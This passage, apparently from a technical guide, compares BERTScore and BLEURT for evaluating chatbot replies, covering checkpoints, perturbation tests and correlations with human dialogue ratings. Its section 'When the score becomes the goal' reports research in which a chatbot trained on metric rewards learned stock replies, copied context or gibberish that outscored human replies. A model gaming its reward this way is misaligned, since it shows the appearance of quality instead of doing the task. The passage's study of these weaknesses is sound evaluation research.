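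BLEURT uses BERT, so the fairest comparison is with BERTScore using the same encoder. On the 2017 data, BERTScore with BERT had a Pearson correlation of 0.732, and BLEURT raised this to 0.818 by training on ratings. Switching BERTScore from BERT to RoBERTa raised it only to 0.768.

BLEURT's lead over BERTScore then shrank, although its training data grew from 5,360 ratings to 147,691. By 2019 the two metrics had the same average DARR, and BERTScore with RoBERTa was ahead for four of the seven languages. BLEURT still led on Kendall's correlation. DARR is the same calculation without the pairs of translations that raters scored within 25 points of each other, so BLEURT's remaining lead has to come from those pairs, where ratings are least reliable. The 2018 and 2019 ratings were also noisier overall, which limits how well any metric can do.

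The gain in average Kendall correlation from the Wikipedia stage also shrank, from 0.027 in 2017 to 0.006 in 2019. The stage helped the 12-layer model more than the 24-layer one, and in most comparisons the smaller model with it did about as well as the larger model without it.

*Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison on the 2019 data. At the sentence level, a retrained BLEURT had an average DARR of 0.339, and BERTScore had 0.330. At the system level, both had a Pearson correlation of 0.966. A plain 12-layer BERT without the Wikipedia stage had the best system-level result among the English-only models (0.974) but the worst sentence-level result in the comparison (0.296).

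### Weak translations for training, strong ones for testing

Chatbots today write far better text than the translation systems whose output trained BLEURT, so quality drift matters a good deal here. Sellam and colleagues tested it by splitting the 2017 data unevenly. They sorted the translations by rating into ten equal bins, from the worst (bin 1) to the best (bin 10), and kept a translation from bin $B$ with probability

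$$\frac{1}{B^{\alpha}} \text{ for training}, \qquad \frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}} \text{ for testing}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how severe the drift is. At $\alpha = 0$ the data are unchanged. At $\alpha = 1$ a translation from the best bin has a one in ten chance of entering the training data, and at $\alpha = 3$ the chance is one in a thousand. The training set also shrinks, to 30.3% of its original size at $\alpha = 1$ and 11.9% at $\alpha = 3$, so the test combines drift with a shortage of data.

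Every metric agreed less with the raters as the test translations got better, including BLEU and BERTScore, which were not trained on rated translations. Good translations are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones. BLEURT without the Wikipedia stage did worse than BERTScore from $\alpha = 1$ and worse than BLEU from $\alpha = 1.5$. With the Wikipedia stage, it fell below them only at $\alpha = 3$, where it was trained on bad translations and tested on excellent ones.

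BLEURT has now been tested on real drift as well. BLEURT-20, the version that Google recommends, was trained on ratings that end in 2019. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) lists BLEURT-20's results on the 2024 WMT data next to those of BERTScore. The accuracies below measure how often a metric put two systems, or two translations of one sentence, in the same order as expert raters did. Guessing would score about 0.5 at the system level.

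| Translation | BERTScore, systems | BLEURT-20, systems | BERTScore, sentences | BLEURT-20, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.749 | 0.881 | 0.435 | 0.486 |
| English to Spanish | 0.587 | 0.695 | 0.682 | 0.681 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.451 | 0.484 |

BLEURT-20 ranked systems clearly better than BERTScore in all three cases, five years after its training data ended. The sentence-level scores need a separate baseline because the measure counts ties, so 0.5 is not a natural one. One entry in the same comparison, which uses only the reference and ignores the translation, scored 0.429, 0.680 and 0.435. BERTScore scored barely higher, as did BLEURT-20 for Spanish.

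Newer translation metrics have overtaken both. Anugraha and colleagues searched for the best weighted combination of nine metrics, and BLEURT and BERTScore received a weight of zero once the search included MetricX-23 and two versions of COMET, later metrics that, like BLEURT, learn from human ratings. MetricX-25 (Juraska, Domhan et al., 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*) still takes this approach, but with Gemma 3, a much larger language model.

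Human references have also fallen in rank against machine translations. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at WMT campaigns in which experts rated the human reference along with the machine translations, without treating it as the standard. A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none in 2024, when the references placed second, sixth, eighth and ninth. BERTScore can't score anything above a copy of the reference, and BLEURT's training pushes it towards the same limit. If a chatbot's replies are better than the references, neither metric can register the improvement, and the ways in which the replies are better will probably lower their scores.

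### Moving to a new task

Sellam and colleagues also tested BLEURT on WebNLG, a 2017 competition in which programs turned sets of one to five facts into English descriptions. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object. The data had 4,677 rated pairs from nine programs, with separate ratings for meaning, grammar and fluency. Each set of facts had one to three references, and when there was more than one, they kept the highest score.

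They varied how much of the WebNLG data the model could learn from:

- Plain BERT, with neither the Wikipedia stage nor translation ratings, needed about a third of the data to beat the older metrics on most of the tests. It still lagged on meaning when the test programs were new to it.
- With the Wikipedia stage, BLEURT was competitive after 836 rated examples.
- With the Wikipedia stage and the translation ratings, it was comparable to BERTScore without any WebNLG examples at all.

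On WebNLG, a task it had never trained on, BLEURT was about as good as BERTScore, and it did better only after training on ratings for that task. Moving to dialogue would be harder, since in WebNLG the given facts determine the content of a good description.

### Which checkpoint to use

Google has released more than ten BLEURT checkpoints. The first were English-only models trained in the stages described above, in Tiny (2 layers), Base (12 layers) and Large (24 layers) sizes. In October 2021, BLEURT-20 replaced them as the recommended checkpoint. Its encoder is RemBERT, a 32-layer BERT variant trained on text in 104 languages.

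BLEURT-20 skips the original's warm-up stage. Sellam, Pu and colleagues had tried that stage with text in several languages and found the evidence inconclusive, so they trained a multilingual encoder directly on the ratings. BLEURT-20 was trained the same way. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, a page in the code's documentation, it was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs from 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 artificial pairs. Some of the artificial pairs are "perfect", with the reference copied as the candidate, and others are "catastrophic", with randomly chosen tokens. The nine signals were not used, so the drift experiment with artificially skewed data is evidence about the older checkpoints but only weak evidence about this one.

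RemBERT is slow, so Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, made smaller versions by distillation. They ran the large model on about 80 million altered Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages and trained small models to reproduce its scores. The documentation compares the released versions on WMT data from 2020, with Kendall correlations at the sentence level:

| Checkpoint | Parameters | Correlation, into English | Correlation, out of English | Minutes per 1,000 pairs, no GPU | Minutes per 1,000 pairs, GPU |
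|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 579 million | 0.228 | 0.520 | 80.4 | 3.8 |
| BLEURT-20-D12 | 167 million | 0.219 | 0.467 | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| BLEURT-20-D6 | 45 million | 0.211 | 0.429 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D3 | 30 million | 0.191 | 0.385 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

For a chatbot that writes English, the relevant column is translation into English, where the six-layer version loses little accuracy and takes about a fifteenth of the time without a GPU. The loss is much larger for other languages. Scoring five chatbots on 1,000 conversations with BLEURT-20 takes about 19 minutes on a GPU and nearly seven hours without one. The package has an option to group pairs of similar length, which makes scoring two to ten times faster.

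The older English models remain usable. On the same 2020 data, Pu and colleagues measured 0.212 for the original BLEURT, 0.170 for BLEURT-Tiny and 0.225 for a model nearly identical to BLEURT-20. At the system level, Tiny had 0.761 and the original had 0.762, so a tiny model may do almost as well at ranking systems that differ clearly in quality. Pu and colleagues warn that the system-level figures rest on few systems and noisy ratings. I would still avoid Tiny, since chatbots under comparison are often close in quality.

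Users can easily run Tiny by accident, because Google's package loads a test model of this size if they name no checkpoint. Google Research calls this test model very inaccurate. Hugging Face, whose library many people use to compute metrics, also gives the tiny model as the default on its BLEURT page. A published "BLEURT" score without a checkpoint name could therefore come from a tiny model or a much larger one.

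Length constrains BLEURT more than BERTScore because the reference and the candidate share one input. After the three markers, a 512-token checkpoint has room for 509 tokens of text, and a 128-token one has room for 125. BLEURT cuts off the rest. If the reference and the candidate have 400 tokens each, which is ordinary for a modern chatbot's answer, BLEURT drops at least 291 of the 800 tokens before scoring. BLEURT-20 and its distilled versions accept 512 tokens, but the English models come in both lengths, so it is worth checking which one is in use.

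### What the number means

BLEURT-20 scores lie roughly between 0, for random output, and 1, for perfect output. The linear layer computes a weighted sum without limiting it to a range, so some scores fall below 0 or above 1. A score of 1.04 or −0.10 does not indicate a bug.

The same score can mean quite different things in two checkpoints because the scale comes from the training ratings. BLEURT-20 scores run roughly from 0 to 1, presumably because of the perfect and catastrophic pairs. In the 2017 experiments the ratings were centred on 0, so a model trained on them would give about 0 to an average translation, which is much better than a random string of words.

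Within a single checkpoint, a score of 0.6 is the model's estimate of a translation rating. It doesn't mean that 60% of people would approve of the reply or that the reply is 60% correct. Nobody has established how these estimates correspond to ratings of chatbot replies, so researchers would call the scores uncalibrated, meaning that their values lack a fixed meaning. The order of the scores may still be informative.

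Linearly rescaling one BLEURT checkpoint's scores wouldn't make them comparable with another's. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) explains that translation metrics in general differ in accuracy as well as range, and that linear rescaling corrects only the range. Two BLEURT checkpoints can rank the same two replies in opposite orders, and rescaling doesn't change either order. The distilled versions follow BLEURT-20 closely, but Google Research warns against comparing their scores directly with BLEURT-20's.

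BLEURT has no published equivalent of BERTScore's baseline rescaling. Scoring the replies against shuffled references, as in the previous section, gives a floor for the test set, and scoring each reference against itself gives a ceiling. If a chatbot averages 0.42 and the floor is 0.35, only 0.07 of its score depends on pairing each reply with its own reference. Google Research advises averaging over a whole test set because scores for single texts are noisy.

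### A matching rule or a learned rating

The two metrics differ at every step between the texts and the score:

| Step | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Processes each text separately | Processes both texts as one sequence |
| What it keeps | One vector per token | One vector for the pair |
| Comparison | Finds the most similar partner for each token | Happens inside the encoder |
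| Final calculation | Averages the similarities into precision, recall and F1 | Multiplies the vector by learned weights to get one number |
| Role of human ratings | Helped the developers choose a layer | Set the weights of the whole model |

If the steak reply from the dinner example gets a low BERTScore, the grid shows which tokens had no close match, while a low BLEURT score comes with no such explanation. But BERTScore averages over tokens, so one wrong word in a ten-token reply can lower precision by at most about a tenth of the scale. BLEURT can in principle learn that one word, such as "not", should change the whole rating, because it was trained on translation judges' ratings and, in the older checkpoints, on entailment labels.

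Those judges also applied the standards of translation, where a sentence with no counterpart in the reference is an error. In a chat, such a sentence may be the most useful part of the reply. A BERTScore user can allow for additions by reporting recall instead of F1, but BLEURT returns a single number that already reflects how the judges viewed them. The risotto reply fares even worse, because a translation judge would rightly say that it doesn't express the meaning of the reference. As BLEURT gets better at predicting such judges' ratings, it therefore marks down good replies that differ from the reference more reliably.

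Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT can learn a different scoring standard. Google's package includes a program for further training on a user's ratings, and the WebNLG experiment suggests that several hundred ratings may be enough for a closely related task. With ratings of chat replies, BLEURT could learn to be more lenient about additions or a change of topic, but it would still have no access to the context.

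## Which errors in a reply the two metrics notice

A reply can get a single word wrong, leave something out, add something untrue or answer a different question. BERTScore's matching rule lets us roughly predict how much each error will lower the score. BLEURT has no such rule, so we have to learn its behaviour from experiments. Researchers usually introduce one error into a good text and check whether the score falls. Most of these experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and use translations or summaries. The largest one tested RoBERTa-large and BLEURT-20, which people still use, so its results remain relevant.

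### Measuring a drop in score

For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) collected English machine translations of 1,000 sentences from ten languages and corrected the serious mistakes by hand. They then made altered copies for 35 kinds of change, usually with one new error in each copy. A metric passes a case if it scores the altered copy lower than the corrected translation against the same human reference. BERTScore and BLEURT-20 both passed 98.1% of the time, and BLEU passed 78.7%.

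A pass shows only that the score moved in the right direction. To see how far it moved, one can convert the t statistics that the researchers published. A t statistic is the difference between two average scores divided by its standard error. With $n$ originals and $n$ altered copies,

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

gives the drop in standard deviations, that is, relative to how much scores normally vary from sentence to sentence. These are the converted values, with the researchers' own labels for severity:

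| Change | Severity | Drop in BERTScore | Drop in BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different number | Critical | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| One added word that changes the meaning | Critical | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| An antonym | Critical | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| A negation | Critical | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| A different name | Critical | 1.37 | 2.33 |
| A phrase left out | Major | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| The last word written twice | Minor | 0.38 | 1.09 |
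| The last word written four times | Minor | 1.02 | 2.28 |

BLEURT's score drops more in every row, so it separates good and bad versions more clearly. But neither metric ranks the errors sensibly, because both scores drop more when the last word is written four times than when a negation reverses the sentence's meaning.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared the size of the drop with people's opinion. They altered texts from six tasks, including dialogue, with 34 templates, and asked 15 computer science graduates how much each kind of change would damage a text. With human scores $h$ and metric scores $f$, both from 0 to 1, the deviation for a text $p$ and its altered version $\hat{p}$ is

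$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

If people lower their score from 1 to 0.2 and the metric's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the deviation is −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75. On translations, BERTScore and BLEURT both deviated substantially from human scores after negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers. A metric can deviate this way and still have a pass rate of 98%, because its score can move in the right direction nearly every time but by far too little.

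Scale probably matters here too, since raw BERTScore values occupy a narrow band and can't fall as far as human scores. The narrow band may also explain why BERTScore hardly fell when Sai and colleagues replaced a text with a different correct one, which they treat as a strength of the metric.

### Near-copies against good paraphrases

BERTScore averages over tokens, which can put a wrong reply ahead of a right one. Suppose the reference is "Your table is booked for seven on Friday evening." It has ten tokens, counting the full stop. One candidate is identical except that it has "eight" for "seven". If nine tokens match at 0.99 and "eight" matches "seven" at 0.85, precision and recall are both

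$$\frac{9 \times 0.99 + 0.85}{10} = 0.976$$

A correct paraphrase, "We have reserved you a table for Friday at seven", differs slightly from the reference in almost every token. If its matches average 0.91, the reply with the wrong time scores much higher. These similarities are invented, but Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found the same pattern in real translations.

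One test of BERTScore used machine translations from German that contained errors. Each came with a corrected version, in which a person had fixed only the errors, and an independent human translation. In the easy setting, the independent translation was the reference, and BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. In the hard setting, the corrected version was the reference, and BERTScore ranked the independent translation above the faulty one in only 44% to 50% of cases, except where the error was an untranslated word (73%). BLEU did far worse, ranking the translations correctly in under 50% of cases for every error type in the easy setting and under 13% in the hard one.

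Hanna and Bojar also used essays by learners of English that eleven people had corrected separately. The choice of correct wording affected the score more than the errors did. When one person's corrected sentence was the reference, a second person's version with one remaining error scored 0.841 on average. The same version without the error scored 0.850, and a third person's corrected sentence scored 0.865. The error therefore lowered the score by 0.009, while the two correct versions differed by 0.015. For sentences with five remaining errors, these differences were 0.009 and 0.021.

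BERTScore is particularly weak on function words. On a set of difficult German constructions, it ranked a correct translation above the incorrect ones 75.5% of the time, against 36.2% for BLEU, but only 42.9% of the time when the difficulty lay in function words. In one tag question, the correct translation was "You're crazy, aren't you?" and the incorrect ones included "You're crazy, or?" Some categories of construction have as few as five examples, so the percentages are rough.

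Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) found that BERT-based metrics in general, not just BERTScore, are substantially sensitive to word overlap, as BLEU and ROUGE are. In a comparison, this favours the chatbot that writes most like the references and can hide its factual errors.

### Negations, names and numbers

An added "not" has no counterpart in the reference, so it lowers BERTScore's precision by one token's share and leaves recall nearly unchanged. An antonym lowers the score even less, because opposites occur in similar sentences and so tend to have similar vectors. One antonym case in *DEMETR* changes "the pain" to "the pleasure" in a sentence about an athlete who could not relieve it with medication. BERTScore gave the altered sentence a lower score in 98.3% of the antonym cases and 99.6% of the negations, but the drops in the table are modest.

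BLEURT's drop for negation is more than twice as large, even though BLEURT-20 never learned from the entailment labels that the older checkpoints used.

A wrong name and a wrong number both replace one fact with another, but the wrong name produced the largest BERTScore drop among the critical errors in the table and the wrong number produced the smallest. Hanna and Bojar cite earlier research which found that BERT represents numbers imprecisely. The vectors for "1979" and "1997", the dates in one of the test cases, are presumably close together.

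Karpinska and colleagues also expressed each drop in score as a percentage of the drop from replacing the whole translation with a full stop. For BERTScore, the figure was 4.4% for a wrong number, 6.7% for a pronoun of the wrong gender, and 33% for writing the entire sentence in lower case. A chatbot that types in lower case could therefore lose more points than one that gives the wrong opening hours.

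BERTScore gave the reply with the wrong number a lower score in 98.9% of cases. This helps when comparing two replies that differ only in the number. Replies from real chatbots also differ in wording and length, which changes the score by much more than 0.15 standard deviations. For replies with dates, prices or doses, a separate check of the figures is far more useful than either metric.

### Swapped roles

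"Anna will call Tom" and "Tom will call Anna" contain the same tokens, so only differences in their contextual embeddings can lower BERTScore. The paraphrase test by Zhang and colleagues, which included pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", suggests that these differences help somewhat but that BERTScore still makes many mistakes.

BLEURT could in principle learn that order matters. Sai and colleagues found that its scores responded to jumbled words roughly as people's did, while BERTScore's did not. Both metrics passed every case in which *DEMETR* shuffled all the words of a sentence. But shuffling also makes a sentence ungrammatical, which could lower the score by itself, so these results probably overstate how well either metric would do on a fluent sentence with swapped roles, such as "Tom will call Anna".

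### Omissions

An omission lowers BERTScore's recall but may not lower precision, because the rest of the reply can be entirely correct. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut more and more off the end of human-written summaries of news articles and scored what remained against ten other summaries of the same article. Recall fell as expected, but precision rose and cancelled the effect, so F1 did not fall.

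Different summaries of an article may resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end, in which case cutting the end removes the worst matches. Every metric passed the same truncation test on translations of single sentences, since two human translations usually differ by only a few words. Chat replies vary more than translations do, so a chatbot that stops halfway through an answer may well keep its BERTScore F1.

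He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. But recall failed their test in which the "summary" was a copy of the source, because a long enough text contains a match for nearly everything in the reference. A chatbot could get high recall for the same reason by pasting in a whole help page.

BLEURT isn't on their list of failures, but they tested it only on translation. In *DEMETR*, BLEURT passed 97.1% of the cases with a missing phrase, and BERTScore passed 94.2%.

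### Invented details, and a study of dialogue from 2026

Both metrics tend to lower a reply's score for details that aren't in the reference. They have no other facts to check those details against, so they score an invented detail much like a useful one. The penalty for a plausible addition may be small. In one *DEMETR* example, an added word turned a sentence about plants into "Power plants look their best when they are in a natural environment", and additions of this kind lowered BERTScore by only 0.43 standard deviations.

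More recently, in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) tested BLEURT but not BERTScore on chatbot sentences. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a fairly small language model from 2019, to turn structured instructions into sentences. Each instruction names a dialogue act, such as informing or greeting, and usually lists some facts to mention. The four datasets covered restaurants (E2E), video games (ViGGO), bookings and travel (MultiWOZ) and health coaching (EMPATHIC).

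The main aim was to find out whether the model writes better sentences when each instruction comes with an example, meaning a similar instruction and the sentence that goes with it. Vázquez and Torres chose the examples in three ways. The closest kind had the same dialogue act and the same types of fact as the instruction. For every instruction the model wrote five sentences, which they scored with five measures:

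- BLEU and BLEURT compared the sentence with the references.
- LaBSE, a sentence encoder, turned each text into a single vector, and the score was the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
- Slot accuracy was the share of the required facts that appeared in the sentence.
- Dialogue act accuracy was how often a classifier could recover the intended act from the sentence.

In this table, the first number in each cell is the average without an example and the second is the average with the closest kind of example:

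| Dataset | BLEU | BLEURT | LaBSE | Slot accuracy | Dialogue act accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.67 | – |
| ViGGO | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| EMPATHIC | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.70 |

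The example helped only on EMPATHIC, the smallest dataset. BLEURT, LaBSE and slot accuracy agree on the better version in all four rows, as does dialogue act accuracy where it applies (E2E has only one dialogue act). BLEU disagrees on MultiWOZ. The agreement is encouraging for BLEURT, but the setting is easy because the instruction fixes what the sentence should say.

Vázquez and Torres read individual outputs and concluded that BLEURT picks up omissions and subtle errors that LaBSE misses. Their best example is a sentence about the game *Tony Hawk's Pro Skater 3*, which is rated T, for Teen. The model wrote that the game "has a t (for teen) rating and is rated t (for physical)". LaBSE scored this 0.92 and BLEURT 0.61. Slot accuracy was a perfect 1.00, because the sentence included all the required facts and slot accuracy ignores invented ones.

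BLEURT's 0.61 and LaBSE's 0.92 can't be compared directly because the two metrics have different scales. BLEURT averaged 0.65 on this dataset without the added example, so 0.61 is only slightly below average. LaBSE averaged 0.82, so 0.92 is well above average. Relative to these averages, BLEURT correctly scored the sentence lower than LaBSE did, but its score alone would have given a user no reason to suspect an invented rating.

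The evidence on omissions is even weaker. For one game with a long list of facts, the model's sentences included 82% of the facts without an added example and 33% with one. BLEURT fell from 0.70 to 0.56, and LaBSE fell further, from 0.89 to 0.68. The two researchers also chose the outputs on which the metrics disagreed most, so these cases don't show how often BLEURT is the better metric.

### Repetition

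BERTScore usually falls when a reply repeats a word. Each repeat can match the same reference token, but the repeats get somewhat different vectors, which lowers the score. In *DEMETR*, the score fell in 97.5% of cases where the last word appeared twice and in 99.9% of those where it appeared four times. BERTScore was also not among the metrics that failed a repetition test by He and colleagues.

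These tests repeat words within a single text. In conversation, chatbots more often repeat something from an earlier turn, which neither metric can detect because neither takes the earlier turns as input. If the repeated sentence resembles the reference, the repetition doesn't lower the score.

### Generic replies

Sai and colleagues replaced chatbot replies with "ok", "thanks" or "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" Their annotators penalized these replies heavily, because a chatbot that often answers this way is undesirable. None of the metrics was sensitive to the change. But the penalty is partly about the whole conversation, and "ok" can be a good answer to a single message.

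Vázquez and Torres report a case of the opposite kind. A model instructed only to express agreement wrote "Sure." The dataset has 91 references for this instruction, including "Absolutely", "Yeah" and "I totally understand". LaBSE scored the reply 0.56 and BLEURT scored it 0.09, close to what BLEURT-20 gives random output. They consider "Sure." a good reply and suggest that the low BLEURT score came from differences in emphasis among the ways of agreeing.

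The way they combined references probably contributed. They compared each output with all the references and seem to have averaged the results, so "Sure." lost points for every reference that agreed in different words. Similarly, "Hello!" scored only 0.05 under BLEU, although "Hello." was one of its 25 references. Whatever the cause, the 0.09 is not evidence that BLEURT can detect dull replies, because the instruction in this conversation called for a dull reply.

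### Fluent replies that miss the question

Both metrics detect replies that are unrelated to the reference. They passed every *DEMETR* case in which an unrelated sentence replaced the translation. Replies that are on topic but don't answer the question, like the steak reply in the dinner example, are harder to detect. Neither metric takes the question as input, so they can detect the mistake only by comparing the reply with the reference.

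BLEURT did fairly well in one case from the 2026 study. The coach was supposed to open a topic, and the reference was "Let's talk about travel." Without an added example, the model wrote fluent but wrong sentences such as "We will travel together." With one, it mostly wrote "Let's talk about travel" or something close. BLEURT averaged 0.36 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. Slot accuracy was higher for the wrong sentences, 0.80 to 0.67, because they more often contained the required word.

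BLEURT worked here because the good sentences were near-copies of the reference. If the model had opened the topic with "Been anywhere nice lately?", the reply would have been good, but BLEURT would probably have scored it low too.

### Social bias

Encoders absorb some of the stereotypes in the human writing they learn from, which can affect the scores. Sun and colleagues reported social bias in BERTScore-type metrics in 2022. Separate research from the same year, cited by He and colleagues, found that some metrics are not robust to dialects. For a chatbot that serves a varied public, it makes sense to score pairs of replies that differ only in a pronoun, a name or a dialect form and look for systematic gaps between their scores.

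### When the score becomes the goal

All the tests above use errors that a researcher thought of. The results differ when a program searches for high-scoring replies by itself. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained Blenderbot, a chatbot from 2020, with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was the score from a reference-free metric. They ran 7,500 updates for each combination of metric and dataset and repeated every run ten times.

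Blenderbot usually settled on giving the same reply to everything, copying parts of the context, or filling a fixed template with words from the context. With the MAUDE metric and a dataset of everyday conversations, its fixed reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" That reply averaged 0.985, while human replies averaged 0.898. Another metric gave 0.813 to a string of swear words and symbols and 0.0024 to human replies. But on a different dataset, MAUDE's fixed reply scored 0.933, below the 0.951 for human replies.

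Deriu and colleagues chose these metrics because the scores correlated well with human ratings. That correlation was measured on replies that chatbots and people normally write. Training can push a chatbot towards replies that no rater saw, and the metrics' scores for those replies may have little to do with quality.

Comparing replies with a reference gives BLEURT some protection against exploitation, since a fixed reply can't resemble every reference, but the protection is incomplete. In 2023, Yan and colleagues found that BLEURT gives high scores to certain fixed outputs whatever the input. BLEURT-20's training on random tokens should help against gibberish, but not necessarily against other worthless outputs. BERTScore has no learned scoring layer to exploit, though a chatbot trained on its recall could still raise its score by writing long replies that cover many possible references.

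Few people train a chatbot directly on these scores, but many use them to choose among prompts or model versions. Picking the best of fifty prompts by BLEURT also favors replies that exploit the metric's weaknesses, though far more weakly than thousands of training updates would. Reading a few dozen of the winner's replies is a quick safeguard, since stock replies and copied context are easy to spot when several replies are side by side.

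## How well the scores follow human ratings of dialogue

Planted errors show what lowers a score, but the replies of two real chatbots differ in many ways at once. BERTScore and BLEURT can help compare the chatbots only if the scores tend to be higher for the replies that people prefer. The test is again how well the scores correlate with human ratings.

### Collecting the ratings

Yeh and colleagues describe how researchers usually collect human ratings. Researchers train chatbots on part of an existing collection of conversations and have each chatbot reply to contexts from the rest. They then pay people, mostly through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, to read each reply in context and rate its quality.

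Raters usually don't read the reference, so even a perfect measure of closeness to it would follow the ratings only to the extent that replies close to the reference are also good.

### Twenty-three metrics on the same replies

Until 2021, developers of dialogue metrics mostly tested them on different datasets, which made the results hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten datasets. Six of the datasets have a human reference for every context, which BERTScore and BLEURT require. The table gives turn-level Pearson correlations for those six, with "n.s." for values that are not statistically distinguishable from zero:

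| Dataset | Type of conversation | Replies | BERTScore | BLEURT | METEOR | Best metric made for dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | About interesting facts | 300 | 0.298 | 0.216 | 0.336 | 0.412 (USR) |
| PersonaChat | Strangers with assigned personalities | 240 | 0.152 | 0.065 n.s. | 0.253 | 0.495 (USL-H) |
| ConvAI2 | A later version of PersonaChat | 600 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.566 (GRADE) |
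| DailyDialog | Everyday life | 300 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.096 n.s. | 0.337 (DEB) |
| EmpatheticDialogue | Emotional experiences | 300 | 0.046 n.s. | 0.087 n.s. | 0.118 | 0.356 (DEB) |
| DSTC6 | Twitter | 40,000 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.307 | 0.326 (Deep AM-FM) |

Four of the five metrics in the last column score the reply against the context and ignore the reference. USR combines models for fluency, relevance and the use of background facts. USL-H also combines three models, one of which checks grammar. GRADE follows how the topic moves from turn to turn. DEB is a BERT model with extra training on Reddit conversations and on replies that people wrote to be misleading. The fifth metric, Deep AM-FM, compares the reply with the reference.

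On five of the six datasets, BERTScore and BLEURT follow human ratings much less closely than the best dialogue metric. On the sixth, DSTC6, BERTScore has the highest turn-level correlation of any metric in the study. Its replies come from chatbots built on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Yeh and colleagues suggest that such replies often consist of irrelevant words, which any comparison with a reference will penalise.

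The last column makes the dialogue metrics look slightly better than they are, because it shows the best one for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. The TopicalChat and PersonaChat ratings come from the USR paper, and the ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogue ratings come from the GRADE paper. These metrics can do badly on ratings collected by other groups. GRADE has a correlation of 0.200 on TopicalChat, lower than BERTScore's, and USR has 0.057 on DailyDialog, lower than BLEURT's.

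Averaged over the six datasets, METEOR, a word-matching metric from 2005, has a correlation of 0.209 with human ratings, against 0.203 for BERTScore and 0.166 for BLEURT. Yeh and colleagues say that pretrained encoders help on the three GRADE datasets, where the chatbots are better. BERTScore and BLEURT average 0.133 and 0.129 there, far above BLEU's 0.009 but only slightly above METEOR's 0.120.

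The study lists BERT as the encoder for both metrics, so its BLEURT is probably an English-only model, not BLEURT-20, and its BERTScore may not use RoBERTa-large, the current default. On translation, a better encoder modestly improved correlations with human ratings. A similar improvement on dialogue would not close the gap to the best dialogue metrics.

Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores of all the metrics. This simple average correlated with human ratings at 0.459 on TopicalChat, 0.522 on PersonaChat and 0.366 on EmpatheticDialogue, higher than any single metric, and it tied with GRADE on ConvAI2. The metrics evidently make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. BERTScore and BLEURT add less to the average than one might hope, because their scores correlate strongly with each other and with the word-counting metrics.

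### What a correlation of 0.30 is worth

Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. BERTScore's correlation with human ratings on TopicalChat is 0.298, so its scores account for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. On PersonaChat, they account for about 2%.

A correlation also implies how often a metric puts two replies in the same order as the raters. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in the same order is

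$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. For 0.30 this gives about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. For GRADE's 0.566 on ConvAI2 it gives 69%. Real ratings on a five-point scale don't follow a bell curve exactly, so these percentages are approximate. They still show why nobody should use BERTScore to decide which of two replies is better.

The two metrics' correlations with human ratings are much higher for translation, at about 0.5 to 0.8, than for dialogue, at about 0.2. On the 2017 WMT data, BLEURT's correlation of 0.818 corresponds to putting about 80% of pairs of translations in the same order as human raters did. Later years were harder, but the Kendall correlations of about 0.33 on the 2019 data still correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.5 if the data are normally distributed.

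The dialogue figures are also imprecise, because most of the datasets are small. To get a 95% interval, one transforms the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, moves 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforms back. With $n$ replies the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, so for BERTScore on TopicalChat

$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.298) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{297}} = 0.307 \pm 0.114$$

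which becomes an interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.40. For BLEURT's 0.216 the interval is roughly 0.11 to 0.32.

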